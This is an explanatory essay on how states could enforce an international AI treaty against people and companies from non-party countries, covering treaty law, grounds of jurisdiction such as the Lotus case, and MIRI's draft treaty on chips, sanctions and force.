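# Enforcing AI rules against people and companies from countries outside the treaty

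## What does it mean to enforce AI rules against people from countries that have not agreed to them?

An international AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit or control some kinds of AI development, such as the training of the most capable models, usually called frontier models. The treaty directly binds only the states that join it. To regulate engineers, companies and data centres, each member has to pass its own laws, which its police, regulators and courts then apply. The problem of outsiders arises when a person or company from a state that never joined, and so has no duty under the treaty to pass such laws, does something that the treaty prohibits and the members want to stop.

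Countries outside the treaty matter because AI work can move to them. A large training run needs specialised chips, electricity and skilled people, and none of these is tied to one place as a uranium deposit is. If a group of states bans some kind of training, a developer who wants to continue has a reason to move to a country outside the group, and the danger may well spread beyond that country.

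Most governments already face a milder version of this problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, but the risks reach every country, so each of the twenty has to govern models made abroad "by companies it cannot license or tax". A treaty that left out a country with a large AI industry would put its members in much the same position towards that country, with more at stake.

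### Who counts as having agreed

Governments negotiate a treaty, a state consents to it, and the treaty comes into force for that state. The state then changes its own law, for example to make an unlicensed training run a crime. In most countries, prosecutors can charge a person with breaking the treaty's rules only after this last step.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the standard code on how states make, interpret and leave treaties. Under it, parties must carry out a treaty in good faith and cannot use their own domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Unless they agree otherwise, a treaty covers each party's entire territory.

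Joining a treaty involves several steps. A *party* is a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A *contracting state* has consented, whether or not the treaty is in force yet. A *third state*, or non-party, is any state that is not a party. The International Law Commission, which drafted these definitions, explained in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) that it used separate terms because some rules depend on what the negotiating states intended and others on whether a state has consented. The Commission also stressed that ratification, as it used the term, is an international act, typically the deposit of a document. A country whose parliament has voted for an AI treaty is therefore still outside it until the government completes that act.

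The word *signatory* can mislead people because signing a treaty does not always make a state a party to it. Some treaties treat a signature as full consent, but many require ratification afterwards. Until a state ratifies one of those, its only duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a ban on certain training runs and then rushed to sponsor one before ratifying might breach this duty, but the government's breach would not by itself make the engineers criminals in any country.

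The only international AI treaty open for signature does not yet bind any of its signatories. It is the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Five ratifications are needed, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which do not include the EU. The convention then takes more than three months to enter into force, so it cannot do so before 2027.

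### The third-state rule

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Lawyers call this basic protection for outsiders *pacta tertiis*, after a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit those who did not make them. In *One Step Forward, Two Step Backwards*, a defence of the International Criminal Court's power over nationals of non-parties, Milaninia (2006) follows the legal scholar Christine Chinkin in tracing the rule to Roman contract law and the equality of sovereign states. Milaninia adds that the rule kept the great powers free of treaties they had not joined, while exceptions to it bound weaker states.

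The next articles describe how an outsider can still come under a treaty's terms. An outsider takes on a duty only if the parties intended the provision to create one and the outsider accepts it expressly and in writing. A government that declined to join an AI treaty could still accept one of its duties, such as allowing inspections of its largest data centres. After that, neither the government nor the treaty's parties could normally change the duty without the other's consent.

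A treaty can confer rights on outside states more easily than obligations, because the law presumes that a state assents to a benefit unless it indicates otherwise. But a state that uses a right must comply with any conditions attached to it. Treaty drafters could use this to gain modest influence over outsiders, for example by offering them access to shared computing power or safety research on condition that they keep to certain limits.

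Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule also becomes customary international law, meaning a general practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. A customary rule can bind a state that never accepted the treaty. This route would do the most for an AI ban, but the evidence for it is thin. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The study counts provisions and does not test for custom, and it leaves out the United States and China, whose practice would weigh heavily. Still, with so little binding law, a customary prohibition on dangerous training seems unlikely to develop any time soon.

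Hardly anyone disputes the third-state rule itself. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the parallel article in a later convention on treaties involving international organisations, reports that the drafters scarcely debated the principle and argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions.

Article 34 concerns the rights and duties of states, which raises the question of whether an AI treaty imposes anything on a foreign engineer's home state when a party to the treaty arrests the engineer under its own criminal law. One could argue that it does, as opponents of the International Criminal Court have argued about their own nationals. Milaninia replies that a state has no exclusive right to judge its citizens, since the country where a crime takes place may also try them, so the home state loses nothing. This reply looks sound for an engineer who worked inside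 a party's territory. It is weaker for one who never left home, because no party can then point to its own territory as the place of the crime.

### Making law, holding trials and making arrests

Whether a party may act against that engineer depends on its jurisdiction, meaning a state's legal authority over people and events. There are three kinds of jurisdiction, which differ in reach. Jurisdiction to *prescribe* is a state's authority to make its law apply to particular people or conduct. Jurisdiction to *adjudicate* is the authority of its courts to hear a case about them. Jurisdiction to *enforce* is the authority to use coercive measures such as arrests, searches, seizures and shutdowns.

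Telephone fraud shows the difference between applying a law to someone abroad and arresting him there. Suppose a man in Country B rings pensioners in Country A, pretends to be from their bank and empties their accounts. Country A can make this a crime under its own law, even though he is a foreigner acting from abroad, because the victims and the losses are in Country A. Its courts can try him if he comes before them, and some countries would try him in his absence. Its police can arrest him if he later travels to Country A, but they cannot arrest him in Country B unless Country B agrees.

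The best-known statement of that last limit is the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. The limits on law-making are looser. A state needs a recognised link to the conduct, such as its territory, its nationals or a threat to its security, but it can pass a law without sending officers across a border. A state can therefore outlaw much conduct abroad that it cannot lawfully stop.

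Enforcement at home can still hurt someone abroad. Country A may order its own telephone company to block the caller's number and its own banks to freeze the transfers. The fraud then stops making money, even though nobody has arrested the caller and he may never see a courtroom. Much of what treaty members could do about a foreign AI project works this way. They would act on the chips, firms, bank accounts and customers within their reach, rather than arrest the developer.

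### The four cases

How much a party can do depends mostly on where the work happens and where the person is. Suppose a treaty prohibits a certain kind of training run and every party has made such runs a crime. An engineer is a citizen of a state that has not joined, and at home the work is legal. Four situations then need separate treatment:

1. She does the prohibited work inside a party.
2. She works from home, but on chips in a party or through a company there.
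3. She does the work wholly at home, and afterwards travels to a party.
4. She does the work wholly at home and stays there.

Case 1 is the simplest. A state's criminal law ordinarily applies to everyone on its territory, so her nationality makes little difference (diplomats are one exception). The party can make the law, arrest her and try her without asking anything of her home state. The practical difficulty is finding out about the work in time.

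In case 2, treaty parties can reach the engineer's tools but not the engineer. If she rents computing power from a data centre in a party's territory, the authorities there can order the operator to close her account and keep the records. They may also have a claim to prosecute her, since part of the conduct took place on machines in their territory, but they cannot arrest her in her own country. They can still stop the run without punishing her, and stopping the run is what matters for preventing a disaster. This assumes that some party has control over the chips or the company. Such an order would not reach chips that a firm sold to her country years ago and that are now in a warehouse there, although a party may claim that its export rules still apply to them.

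In Case 3, by contrast, arresting her is physically easy once she lands, but it is unclear whether the party's law validly applied to her when she was a foreigner in a foreign country, doing something legal there. If it did not, the arrest has no proper basis, however dangerous the project was. The arrest may also come months after the training run has finished, when other people already have copies of the model.

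In case 4, the parties may be able to pass a law against what the engineer does, and a court may even issue a warrant, but the parties cannot carry it out. They can only persuade her government to act, ask it to hand her over, press it through trade and finance, or use force on its territory. All of these options involve her home state, so much depends on that state's attitude. A government that finds the project as alarming as the treaty members do can quickly close it under its own law. One that lacks only the laws or inspectors may welcome help. If the government is paying for the project, the engineer is close to being its agent, so any dispute about her is also a dispute with that government.

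The same scheme applies to companies with small changes. A company's place of incorporation counts as its nationality, and having a branch office, assets or customers in a treaty country brings it within that country's reach, as travelling there does for a person. Companies tend to be easier to reach than people, since few large AI firms can do without foreign chips, investors or markets.

### What exists in late 2026

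Very little of this has been tested on AI, because no treaty in force limits frontier development. The Council of Europe (2026), in its notice of Albania's signature in June, called its convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but the convention will not be binding until enough states ratify it.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion would mostly cover the training of an unreleased frontier model. The closest the convention comes to a prohibition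 is requiring each party to assess whether certain *uses* of AI call for a moratorium or ban.

The convention encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with its terms and join it. It contains no sanctions or powers of arrest against nationals of non-parties. A party may also leave by giving a little over three months' notice, which is less time than it takes to build a data centre.

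Other commitments are voluntary. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Such promises can change how the companies that make them behave, but they give no state a legal claim against a developer that did not join.

The binding rules are therefore in domestic and EU law. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the convention's principles to private companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. A foreign developer comes under these rules by doing business in Europe, so a project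 with no European customers could largely escape them.

Other countries' laws do not fill this gap either. Schwab and colleagues found that the prohibitions in their sample concern what someone does with an AI system almost four times as often as what the system is able to do, so enforcement usually has to wait until harm occurs. A ban on building dangerous systems would have to act earlier. Detailed plans for such a ban exist only as drafts, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks).

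## What would the draft AI treaties do about outsiders?

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would bind only the states that joined it, but several of its fifteen articles concern outsiders. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and offer the text, with a commentary on each article, as an example for governments to renegotiate. The United States and China would found the coalition and then try to recruit as many other states as possible.

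The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer carries out while it adjusts a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size could easily exceed the threshold for approval but would be poorly suited to a prohibited run.

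These limits are low enough that a country outside the treaty could exceed the upper one just by repeating work that companies had finished by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The conference version, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps the same thresholds and refers readers to the longer report for the treaty text. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also describes its numbers as best guesses. It considers a gentler treaty that would only keep open the option of stopping AI research later, and advises against it.

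### Why the drafters want to reach every country

Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

This reasoning sets a stricter standard than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has met. The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. If the drafters are right about the danger, four such exceptions would mean an AI treaty had failed. Someone who expects AI to do serious but limited damage has much less reason to pursue every outsider, and would find the draft's harsher clauses hard to justify.

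Outsiders could also weaken the treaty without building a superintelligence. In a follow-up post on non-parties, MIRI's technical governance team describes how a member could secretly offshore its research to a partner country that nobody monitors. Other members that suspected this would have less reason to keep their own promises. The team also worries about talent flight, since few people can advance frontier AI and even a handful could greatly help a weak programme abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and report a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical. If so, a treaty that controlled machines but not people would have a significant gap, though such a small group would also be easier to track.

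Research abroad also matters because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut it threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations would achieve in a little over four years what now takes 10²⁴. Sixteen chips could then do in a week what the treaty was meant to prevent. MIRI is less worried about this route in its post, where it expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's hardware advantage.

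A developer outside the treaty has no compliance costs and can undercut competitors inside it, which gives companies in undecided countries a motive to lobby against joining. Small countries may also hesitate because monitoring outsiders costs a lot relative to the size of their economies. These are all predictions that haven't been tested, because there has never been a treaty of this kind.

### What members would owe one another

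Under Article I, each party gives up superintelligence and prevents its development within its own borders and jurisdiction. Each party also has a looser duty concerning outsiders, under which it "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent such development in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary*, a later and shorter account of the draft, confirms that members do not have to enforce the ban on non-signatories themselves.

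A member could therefore comply by not interfering. Refusals to cooperate would be harder to judge. Suppose one member wants to try a foreign engineer, and a court in another member state declines to extradite her because she broke no law there. The second state has arguably impeded a reasonable measure, but the draft does not define "reasonable". The Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, would probably settle the question, since it decides whether a party has violated the agreement.

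### Denying outsiders the hardware

Most of the pressure on outsiders would come from restricting their access to AI chips. Under Article I, only parties may have the AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Articles V and VII require monitoring of the parties' own clusters. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips, or of the equipment for making them, to a non-party state or an entity outside the parties' territory.

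Another paragraph of Article VI would let members sell advanced non-AI chips to outsiders only with authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre process or newer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Read literally, this would let the coalition restrict much of an outsider's supply of everyday electronics. That would put far more pressure on outsiders than a ban on AI chips alone, but it could also antagonise governments that have no AI project.

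Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries, because the draft does not forbid it. But the chips would be in monitored facilities, and Article IV bars members from permitting a prohibited run by any entity within their jurisdiction. In case 2, the engineer works from home but uses chips in a member country, so that country would have to stop her run. Scher and colleagues add that members could go further and cut outsiders off from rented chips or AI models.

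According to MIRI's post, the stock of chips that an outsider already owns would dwindle as the chips wear out and become obsolete, but that takes years. Smuggling would also replace some of them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, despite American export controls.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, states that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have some of their costs paid. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), commits the parties in Article 7 to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI globally. The articles after it provide for an emergency hotline, protection of whistleblowers,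 talks to prevent an arms race and a review conference at least once a year. Global sharing helps countries that lack the means to join, but it also lets governments benefit without accepting any limits. The MIRI draft avoids that problem but makes membership feel less voluntary.

Taiwan would be the most awkward outsider. Its largest chip maker, TSMC, fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and Taiwan could hardly join as a state if China had founded the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear safeguards, in which Taiwan declares itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency. Because Taiwan would consent, this would be the least contentious way to enforce the rules on an outsider. The draft would need an explicit exception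 for Taiwan, since it currently reserves chip manufacturing for parties.

### Workers, companies and the risk of arrest

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Its fourth paragraph forbids parties to assist the prohibited part of that research, including by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying chips. Scher and colleagues meant this to cover projects split between countries, such as a company in one jurisdiction that hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third. If all three states are parties, each must stop its own part, even if the project is based elsewhere.

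If the worker lives in a non-party, the rule would probably still end the project, because the company's state has to stop it paying her and the chips' state has to cut off her access to them. But nobody has a duty to do anything about the worker herself, and she is free to look for an employer at home. If the company and the chips are also outside the treaty, the rule matters only when a member, or someone in a member's territory, supplies money, knowledge or equipment.

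MIRI's post describes the duties in Article VIII as applying to people wherever they go, and as binding "Parties and their persons". But the article itself names only the parties. A member country's engineers would be bound once their legislature enacted the rule, and whether it applied to them abroad would depend on how that law was written.

The same post contains the draft's most direct threat to individuals. Its writer argues that researchers who cross the members' red lines need to know that they risk arrest, even if they have moved to a non-party to avoid the rules. The writer compares this to nuclear research but does not say which state would make the arrest or under what law. The argument works best for someone who leaves a member country to continue the work, because her own state can usually regulate its nationals abroad. It is harder to apply to the engineer from the four cases,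 who was never a member's citizen and broke no law at home.

Milder tools may do as much to keep researchers from leaving. Article IX allows interviewing people who used to work on restricted topics and monitoring their employment. MIRI's team also wants to offer them paid positions in safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

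### The missing criminal law

Article IX is the closest the draft comes to a criminal code. It requires each party to enact penalties that deter "domestic researchers" from restricted research. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the penalties may have to be severe. But each party would define its own offence, and the article does not cover foreign researchers working abroad.

None of the fifteen articles defines a crime common to all parties, specifies which foreigners a party may prosecute, or obliges a party to try or hand over a suspect found on its territory. The articles on training, chips and inspections deal with states and facilities. Article XI sets out a procedure for disputes between parties, Article XIII provides for tests of new models, and Articles XIV and XV cover amendment and withdrawal. A footnote suggests that parties might explore extending the idea of crimes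 against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to build superintelligence, but the treaty text contains no such provision.

This gap would cause trouble even between members. If one punished unlicensed training as a serious crime and another treated it as a breach of a licence, the second might refuse extradition under the double criminality rule, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. An annex or a companion treaty could define a common offence, and Scher and colleagues expect real governments to divide their provisions among several agreements. The current draft would handle the four cases as follows.

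| Case | What the draft provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She works inside a party | The party must stop the run and penalise prohibited research | A common offence, so penalties could vary between members |
| 2. She works from home with chips or a company in a party | The party must stop the run and any local assistance | Any duty to prosecute her |
| 3. She works at home, then travels to a party | Visa bans may keep her out | Any basis for arresting her, or duty to extradite her |
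| 4. She works at home and stays there | Denial of chips, surveillance, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Any duty on her home state |

Case 3 also shows how two of the tools conflict. A visa ban keeps the engineer out of the coalition's territory, where members could most easily arrest her, so they would have to choose between keeping such people out and trying to arrest them.

### Watching outsiders and using force

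Article X encourages parties to help detect dangerous projects in non-party countries, for example with satellites and signals intelligence, but does not require them to. Scher and colleagues thought a requirement was unnecessary because any state that understood the threat would want to watch for it anyway.

Inspections are a weaker tool against outsiders than MIRI's post implies. The post mentions inspections at 24 hours' notice alongside intelligence collection on non-compliant states. Article X requires the country where a suspected site is located to grant access within that time, but a country outside the treaty has not accepted that duty and could lawfully refuse. The Council may also ask that country for information, but it can decline.

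The whistleblower provisions may be more useful. They protect anyone who supplies credible evidence in good faith, whatever their citizenship. Parties must offer these people and their families asylum, provide travel documents and coordinate a safe route out. An engineer in case 4 who became alarmed by her own project could therefore leave with evidence and find protection. The draft also forbids retaliation against relatives and close associates, but this would not bind a non-party government, so relatives who stayed behind would be exposed.

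Article XII covers what happens if all this fails. A party may invoke it on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's limits. Members would first use trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. They could then turn to Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, or military strikes on hardware and facilities. These must be necessary and proportionate, and a party using them must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. The article rules out annexation and regime change. It does not authorise abductions or arrests, since its targets are machines and buildings. It is doubtful that a treaty can make such force lawful against a state that never joined.

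The article is broader than it first appears. A single party may take a Protective Action without the Council's prior approval, although the Council reviews the action for compliance. In an emergency, the party may also skip the earlier steps. The draft's definitions add that AI development exceeding the training limits without the Technical Body's authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A non-party government that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 for its hospitals could therefore be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. The requirement of necessity should prevent a strike on such a project, but the government would have to rebut the presumption under rules it never accepted.

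Members also promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as provocations or to retaliate for them. If the country under attack is not a party, it has not made this promise.

MIRI's post cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as models for dealing with holdouts. Neither is very encouraging. Iran was a party to the NPT throughout, so it was not a holdout, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

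### When a member leaves

A departing member could be more dangerous than a country that never joined, as it may have a large stock of chips and the factories to make more. Article XV lets a party withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must cooperate in moving its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory to places that the Council approves, or in making them permanently unusable. After that it is a non-party like any other, and Article XII still applies to it.

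Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for this duty to disarm when leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a departing state to give 90 days' notice. The coalition would have a better legal claim against a country that leaves than against one that never joined, because the departing country accepted the exit terms when it joined. But a government that leaves in order to race for superintelligence has little reason to hand over its chips first, and if it refuses, the coalition would again have to rely on sanctions and force.

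The drafters tried to limit the damage a member could do by leaving. The Council may cap yearly chip production so that no member can stockpile chips before it withdraws. The drafters were also more cautious about sales of chip-making equipment than of chips, even between members, in case a country joins, builds up an industry and then leaves. Scher and colleagues discuss stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or locks on new chips that need regular approval from several states. They left these out in favour of minimal deterrents.

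### Rules made by two governments

The draft gives the United States and China more power than any other member or any outsider. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can veto the Technical Body. Inspectors from both countries must approve every training run above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues say amendments need substantial support from the parties, but Article XIV requires only the Council's consensus. Other members may submit recommendations, but the Council can ignore them.

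A state outside the treaty would have even less say. Two rivals that already lead in AI would set the limit on its training runs, decide whether it could buy advanced chips and judge whether an attack on its data centres had been proportionate. Only parties can use the dispute procedure, even for complaints about the misuse of Protective Actions, so an outside country hit by a mistaken strike could not complain under the treaty that authorised the strike. Its government could fairly object that two powers were imposing rules it had no part in making, and that those rules might preserve their lead.

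Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting existing power. They argue that no halt could work without both countries, that a small council can act quickly, and that other states with leverage over AI might join it later. They also point out that the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty, and that both countries would have to accept monitoring of their own chips. These are good reasons to give the two countries a central role, but they don't explain why ordinary members should have no vote on amendments or why a non-party should have no way to contest a strike. Fixing either problem would slow decisions only slightly, because the Technical Body's director can already change thresholds immediately for thirty days when a delay would be dangerous.

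Middle powers could instead form a coalition first and use trade measures to press the superpowers into accepting limits. More governments would then help shape the rules, and the coalition could have real leverage, since the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch and two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. But it would still be imposing limits on states that had not agreed to them, and those states would be the best able to retaliate. A superpower could also fine foreign developers under its own law, without a treaty or anyone else's consent, but it could collect only from people and companies with assets within its reach.

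## When may a state apply its law to what a foreigner does abroad?

Whether such a fine would be lawful depends first on the state's jurisdiction to prescribe, meaning its authority to make law. International lawyers recognise six grounds on which a state can make law for a foreigner abroad: the place of the conduct, the place of its effects, the nationality of the offender, the nationality of the victim, a threat to the state itself, and a small class of crimes that any state may punish. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) treats any one of these grounds as enough, so several states can have jurisdiction over the same conduct at once.

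States now apply their laws abroad much more often than they used to. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) attributes this largely to cross-border travel and the growth of multinational companies.

### The Lotus judgment

The leading case on whether a state needs such a link at all arose from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch during the collision, and the *Boz-Kourt*'s captain. According to the judgment, reprinted in Jeutner's *The Aesthetic Authority of Law* (2025), a Turkish court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds.

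France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice agreed with Turkey. It held that, apart from the bar on enforcement abroad, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" in applying its own laws and courts to foreign events, limited only by specific prohibitions. The Court also reasoned, more narrowly, that the deaths had happened on a Turkish ship, which counted as Turkish territory for this purpose, so Turkey could treat the manslaughter as an offence committed there.

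The judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided the case. But they rejected France's claim to an exclusive right to try Demons by seven to five, because the American judge, Moore, agreed with the majority on that question in his *Dissenting Opinion*. He dissented only because of the Turkish statute in the case, which let Turkey punish foreigners for offences abroad against Turkish citizens.

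Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but reports that nearly all international lawyers disapprove of it, and that treaties since 1952 have reversed its result for collisions. Only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may now prosecute. Serdy separates the Court's broad principle, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, from its narrower rule about offences that take effect on another country's ship. The narrower rule has held up better. In the 2020 *Enrica Lexie* arbitration, over Italian marines who shot two Indian fishermen from an Italian ship, the tribunal found that India had jurisdiction alongside Italy, although the marines' immunity as state officials prevented India from using it.

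The broad principle is the disputed part. Modern textbooks list the situations in which a state has jurisdiction, which would make little sense if it had jurisdiction everywhere by default. Oxman considers the theoretical question unsettled but thinks a state has to show a sufficient link either way. By contrast, Scharf (2001), in *The ICC's Jurisdiction over the Nationals of Non-Party States*, reads the case as putting the burden of proof on whoever objects, and Milaninia also presumes that a claim of jurisdiction is valid.

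Suppose an engineer works in her own country, on that country's chips, and a treaty member outlaws her work. If Scharf is right, her government has to find a rule that forbids the member from doing so. If Oxman is right, the member has to show why her work concerns it. A coalition would be unwise to rely on Scharf's more permissive reading, because it is unpopular and because it would also let the engineer's government make it a crime for the coalition's officials to enforce the treaty against its citizens.

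### Territory and effects

States most often base their jurisdiction on territory. Ships, aircraft and spacecraft similarly come under the law of the state that registered them, so a data centre on a barge or a satellite would still be subject to at least one state's law.

An offence can also be spread over several countries. In *Libman v The Queen* (1985), a man in Toronto ran a telephone operation that sold worthless mining shares to Americans, who sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the prosecution because the fraud had a real and substantial link to Canada. Oxman cites the case for the rule that both the country where a fraud begins and the one where it is carried out may claim jurisdiction over it. The offender does not have to be present in the country that prosecutes. As early as 1927, Moore thought that every country governed by law accepted a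 state's right to punish an act committed on its territory by someone who was physically in another country.

In case 2, the engineer types commands in her own country and the chips are in a member country. Whether she has acted in the member country depends mostly on how it defines the offence. If the offence is carrying out a training run above a certain size, the member's claim to jurisdiction is about as strong as it would be against someone who sets off a bomb there by remote control, because the computing happens in a data centre on its territory. If the offence is doing forbidden research, most of it consists of thinking and writing code in her own country, and a rented account in the member country that only stores her files would be a weak basis for jurisdiction.

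In 2013 a federal court in New York let a civil bribery case against three Hungarian executives go ahead partly because their emails had passed through American servers. A coalition that relied on such weak links to its territory could claim authority over much of the world's AI research, and other governments would certainly protest. It would do better to define the main offence by the computing itself and claim authority only over runs that use chips in its members' territory.

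The effects doctrine covers conduct that takes place entirely abroad but does harm at home. Its best-known case is *United States v. Alcoa* (1945), which concerned foreign companies that had agreed abroad to limit aluminium production. In a passage Scharf quotes, the American court held that a state may impose liability for foreign conduct with "consequences within its borders, which the state reprehends". The court looked for both an intention to affect American imports and an actual effect on them.

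In *Lotus*, the harm was physical and part of the crime itself, since manslaughter requires a death. Later disputes have mostly concerned economic harm and online material, which can affect dozens of countries at once. Oxman notes that some courts apply the doctrine rather broadly to the internet, even though online content potentially affects every state.

A training run confined to a laboratory has no such effect yet. Courts can still sometimes act before harm occurs. In a 1991 case about an agreement in Thailand to smuggle heroin, the Privy Council in London held that a court may try a conspiracy formed abroad to commit a crime in its territory, even if the conspirators have not yet done anything there. But smugglers intend the drugs to arrive, whereas an engineer who believes her model is safe intends no harm. If someone later used the model to shut down a member's power grid, the member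 could invoke the effects doctrine against that person and perhaps against the engineer, but too late to prevent the damage.

### Nationality of the offender and the victim

A state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. In case 4 this allows the engineer's home state to regulate her, but by assumption that state has no law against her work. A treaty member can use this ground only if she is also a national of that member or works for a company that counts as one. Members can use it more often against companies because, depending on the state, a company may count as a national if it is incorporated there, has its headquarters there or, for some purposes, has its controlling owners there.

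Some laws also cover what people did abroad before becoming citizens or residents, as the British War Crimes Act of 1991 does for wartime killings. A similar AI law could apply to researchers who move to a member country after doing the forbidden work. The comparison is poor, though, because the killings violated the laws of war when they happened, whereas the researchers' work was legal when they did it.

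The victim's nationality is a more contested ground for jurisdiction. In *Lotus*, the Court declined to decide whether it is sufficient. States now accept it most readily for terrorism. It helped support the American prosecution of Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man who had hijacked a Jordanian airliner with Americans on board. For AI, it has the same weakness as the effects doctrine, because a training run has no victims until something goes wrong, and the catastrophe that critics of superintelligence fear would leave no courts to try anyone.

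### Threats to the state itself

The protective principle applies to foreigners whose acts abroad threaten a state's security or its basic functions. Loder, one of the strictest judges in *Lotus*, argued in his *Dissenting Opinion* that criminal law has no force outside a state's territory, but he acknowledged a tendency to make an exception for foreigners' offences against the state itself, its safety or its credit. Moore pointed out that France, which objected to Turkey's jurisdiction, claimed this power over foreigners in its own criminal code.

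The usual examples of acts abroad for which a state may punish a foreigner are counterfeiting its currency, forging its documents, lying to its officials and attacking its diplomats. The state may also need some concrete connection to the offender. William Joyce, an American by birth who broadcast Nazi propaganda from Germany, had obtained a British passport by falsely claiming to be British. The House of Lords relied on that passport when it upheld his conviction for treason.

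### Crimes that any state may punish

Under universal jurisdiction, a state needs no link to the crime, because jurisdiction depends on the nature of the crime. Guillaume, in his *Separate opinion* (2002), names piracy as the one case that customary law traditionally recognised. Pirates operate on the high seas, where no state has territory, so often no state could try them if jurisdiction depended on territory.

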